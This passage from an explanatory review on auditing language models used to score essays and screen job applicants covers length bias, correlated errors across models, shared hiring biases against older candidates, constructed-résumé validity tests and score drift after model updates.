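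The bonus also makes the scores look more reliable. Lasting differences between texts have a variance of 1.089 in the models' scores and .871 in the human scores, and by a rough calculation, nearly all of the excess comes from length. Without the bonus, the coefficient for a single call would be about .69 instead of .74. Measurement specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something the test isn't supposed to measure.

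Suppose two groups of learners write equally good requests, but one group's are five words shorter. All three models would score that group about 0.12 points lower under every prompt. An audit that only swapped the writers' names would find no gap, because both versions of each text would have the same length.

Kishore's test finds only features that an auditor thinks to test and that raise the models' scores more than people's. It also assumes that one point represents the same difference in quality on both sets of scores. If the models' scores are more widely spread, the gap between model and human scores will grow with anything related to quality, so Kishore suggests controlling for the human score as well.

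### What agreement between models is worth

Models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models' errors had an average correlation of .39. The number of independent raters that would provide as much information is

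$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's nine models, the result is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, but difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall.

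Models from different companies can still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent raters. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 independent raters. An auditor should therefore choose models that differ in capability as well as in company.

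These tasks have right answers and no demographic cues, so the correlations don't carry over directly to group gaps.

### Ten models that reject the same applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) measured shared bias in hiring across ten open models from ten developers. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to continue text, and a post-trained version, also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt described two candidates for a vacancy in one of 76 occupations, and the model picked one to interview. They varied one candidate's name to signal race and gender, and that candidate's graduation year to signal an age under 35 or over 45.

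The study measured how far models shared their biases by comparing each demographic version of a candidate with the young White male version, then correlating these differences between models. Post-training raised the average correlation by .09, but it raised the correlation between models' general preferences for particular candidates by .38.

When models share preferences, they all reject the same people, a hiring risk that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes. Bone and colleagues count a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose them less than half the time. Independent coin flips would exclude about 1 percent of candidates. The base models excluded 5.6 percent and the post-trained models 17.3 percent. Bone and colleagues acknowledge that most of this increase comes from agreement about qualifications, which isn't demographic bias.

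They also conclude that post-training makes exclusion more unequal, which is true if inequality is measured by the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, but not if it is measured by their ratio. Exclusion rates for the eight demographic groups ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 percent with base models and from 12.2 to 21.7 percent with post-trained ones. The difference grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

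Post-training had its clearest effect on age. It made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Treating the models as a random sample gives an interval of roughly 1 to 6 points for this drop. The shifts towards Black and female candidates are smaller, and the shift for race almost disappears when two of the models are excluded.

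All ten post-trained models chose older candidates 1 to 13 points less often. An employer that averaged the decisions of all ten would still penalize older candidates by about 5.5 points, because averaging only cancels biases that differ between models.

The models' agreement also doesn't show what they are penalizing. Each profile listed a single job title, which stayed the same when the graduation year changed. A senior project engineer who graduated in 1991 seems to have risen more slowly than one who graduated in 2015, so part of the penalty may be for a slow career rather than age. Adding an eleventh model wouldn't settle this, because it would rate the same profiles. The auditor would have to change the profiles, for example by giving older candidates a longer career history.

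### What human ratings can settle

Human scores can expose an error that all the models share, as they did with the length bonus, but only if people don't make the same error. If human raters also mark down older applicants, the models' scores will match theirs and the comparison won't reveal the bias. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier studies that checked hiring models against human ratings or past hires.

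Human raters are also inconsistent. In Kishore's simulation, a single human rater has a generalizability coefficient of .69. On Sunkavalli's English essays, the two trained raters correlated at .62 to .77, depending on the set of essays, so a model that correlates with one of them at .6 may be close to the maximum. The Portuguese essays came with one set of human scores each and no record of who gave them, so nobody can tell how much of a model's apparent error on those essays is the human rater's.

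Sunkavalli still showed that a model can be consistent without being accurate. Nine of the twelve models reached a dependability of .80 across runs with a single call, and the other three needed two calls. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best model's three-run average had a larger typical error against the human scores than the typical difference between two trained raters. More runs would hardly have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical error on the Portuguese essays was 243 points out of 1,000 after three runs, and assuming average run noise, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 242.

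Calibration works better. It corrects each model's severity using anchor essays that people have already scored. With ten anchors, the models' average error on new essays fell from 191 points to 167, and with 100 anchors it fell to 160.

This kind of calibration can't correct a gap between groups, because subtracting the same number from everyone's score leaves the average difference unchanged. To correct it, the auditor would need separate anchors for each group, human scores without group bias, and many essays. With a remaining error of 160 points, 50 anchors per group would measure a group difference in severity only to within about 63 points. Sunkavalli couldn't try this because neither collection records the students' demographics.

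### Résumés with a known right answer

Castleman and colleagues avoid human ratings by constructing pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better by design. They start with a real job posting, have a language model list the required and preferred qualifications, and generate a résumé that meets exactly the requirements. They then remove one to three required qualifications from the résumé to create a weaker candidate, or add preferred ones to create a stronger candidate. A valid rater should choose the stronger candidate in each pair.

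Each equal pair contains two résumés with the same qualifications but different wording and demographic cues. A valid rater should decline to choose between them, which the prompt allows. The table shows how often four of the nine models gave the right answer for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
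| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |

Llama 3.3 70B would pass an audit that used only equal candidates. It treats equals alike partly because it often picks neither candidate, even when one is clearly better. Gemma 3 12B has the opposite problem.

When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When qualifications differed, the models overrated weaker candidates from all four groups at similar rates. These similar rates indicate that demographic cues mostly affect choices between equally qualified candidates, although Castleman and colleagues suggest that the cues may be overriding qualifications.

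The method could rate a model as reliable just because it prefers long résumés. As Kishore's example shows, the stronger résumé is usually longer because it lists more qualifications. Padding the weaker résumé with irrelevant text would test for this. The pairs are also easier to judge than real applications. On résumés posted on Reddit, the models chose the stronger candidate 9 percentage points less often on average.

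### What changes when the model is updated

Even a valid estimate describes only the model version the auditor tested. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
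| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes are larger than chance would explain, and they don't all go in the same direction. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would have fallen by 133 points even though its students wrote no worse.

A uniform shift in severity cancels in a paired comparison, so it changes group gaps in pass rates but not in points. A shift that varies across the scale could also change the gap in points. On two of the four English essay sets, the models were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, and on another they did the reverse. An update that moved all scores closer together would shrink every gap in points.

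*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Models decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much, with only the founder's name and university varying. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and again a year later, with 5,400 calls per model each time.

One model, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier, but its pattern of nine gaps had changed (*p* = .005) even though the prompts were identical. The advantage for graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French over White American names disappeared. Neither change is significant on its own after allowing for differences between names and for nine tests, so the study does not establish which gaps changed. The advantage for women was 0.18 in the first audit and 0.22 in the second.

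Facchini also tested the successors of the other three models. Women and elite graduates still had an advantage in every case, but its size and form changed. The older DeepSeek model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the extra amount for elite graduates fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Mistral's elite advantage fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations because the new model's amounts were less spread out. Even the direction of a gap can change over several generations, as it did in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

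To recheck a gap after a model update, the auditor should give the new version the same profiles, names and prompts, and subtract the old gap from the new one for each pair. The auditor needs to keep the old answers, because the old version may no longer be available. New York accepts a bias audit for up to a year, while the providers Facchini examined promise at most six months' notice before they retire a model.

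Twenty essays were enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five changes in severity. Detecting a change in the gap takes far more data. With the run noise from the earlier worked example, an auditor would need about 1,250 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.05 points, and more if the new version reacts differently to particular profiles. The pairs should cover several prompts, since the new version may also respond differently to wording. A small monthly check of severity is an easy way to notice that a model has changed, but an unchanged average doesn't show that the gap is the same.

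Testing the same version twice also helps. The advantage Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, though the model's name did not change. A difference of that size after an update might therefore have appeared without the update. An auditor needs an equivalence test to claim that a gap has stayed the same.

### Whether identical files should get identical scores

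Paired audits assume that a fair rater gives identical files identical scores, so a rater that gives everyone a 3 passes perfectly. Critics can object that this is the wrong test, because real applicants from different groups rarely have identical files. A rater that ignores names can still disadvantage a group by rewarding things its members have had less chance to acquire, such as an elite degree or an unbroken career. Identical files may also describe people who are not equally able, since someone who earned the same grades while working nights may be the stronger candidate.

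The objection is right that a pass does not prove that a model's screening is valid. Castleman and colleagues consider equal treatment of equal candidates necessary but not sufficient for valid screening. A pass is even weaker evidence if the test is obvious, since the models tested by Vohra and Ravikiran judged otherwise identical applications equal whether they differed in race or in a hobby.

But the objection doesn't excuse a failure. If two files differ only in the name and one consistently scores lower, the name is the cause, whatever the model infers from it. A name is also poor evidence of hardship. An employer that wants to give credit for overcoming obstacles can ask applicants about them and add a criterion to the rubric, where everyone can see it.

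Someone still has to decide which details should be irrelevant. Few people would defend letting a name affect a score, but whether a university should affect it is less clear. Facchini doesn't call the advantage for elite graduates unfair, because there may be an economic justification for it. Testing more prompts and models would give a more precise estimate of that advantage, but it wouldn't settle whether the advantage is justified.

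An employer that wants to claim its tool is fair to actual applicants therefore needs more than a paired audit. It should compare how real applicants from each group score, find the features that account for any difference, and check whether those features predict job performance. For the two groups of learners, that comparison would identify text length as the feature behind the difference, which swapping names can't reveal.
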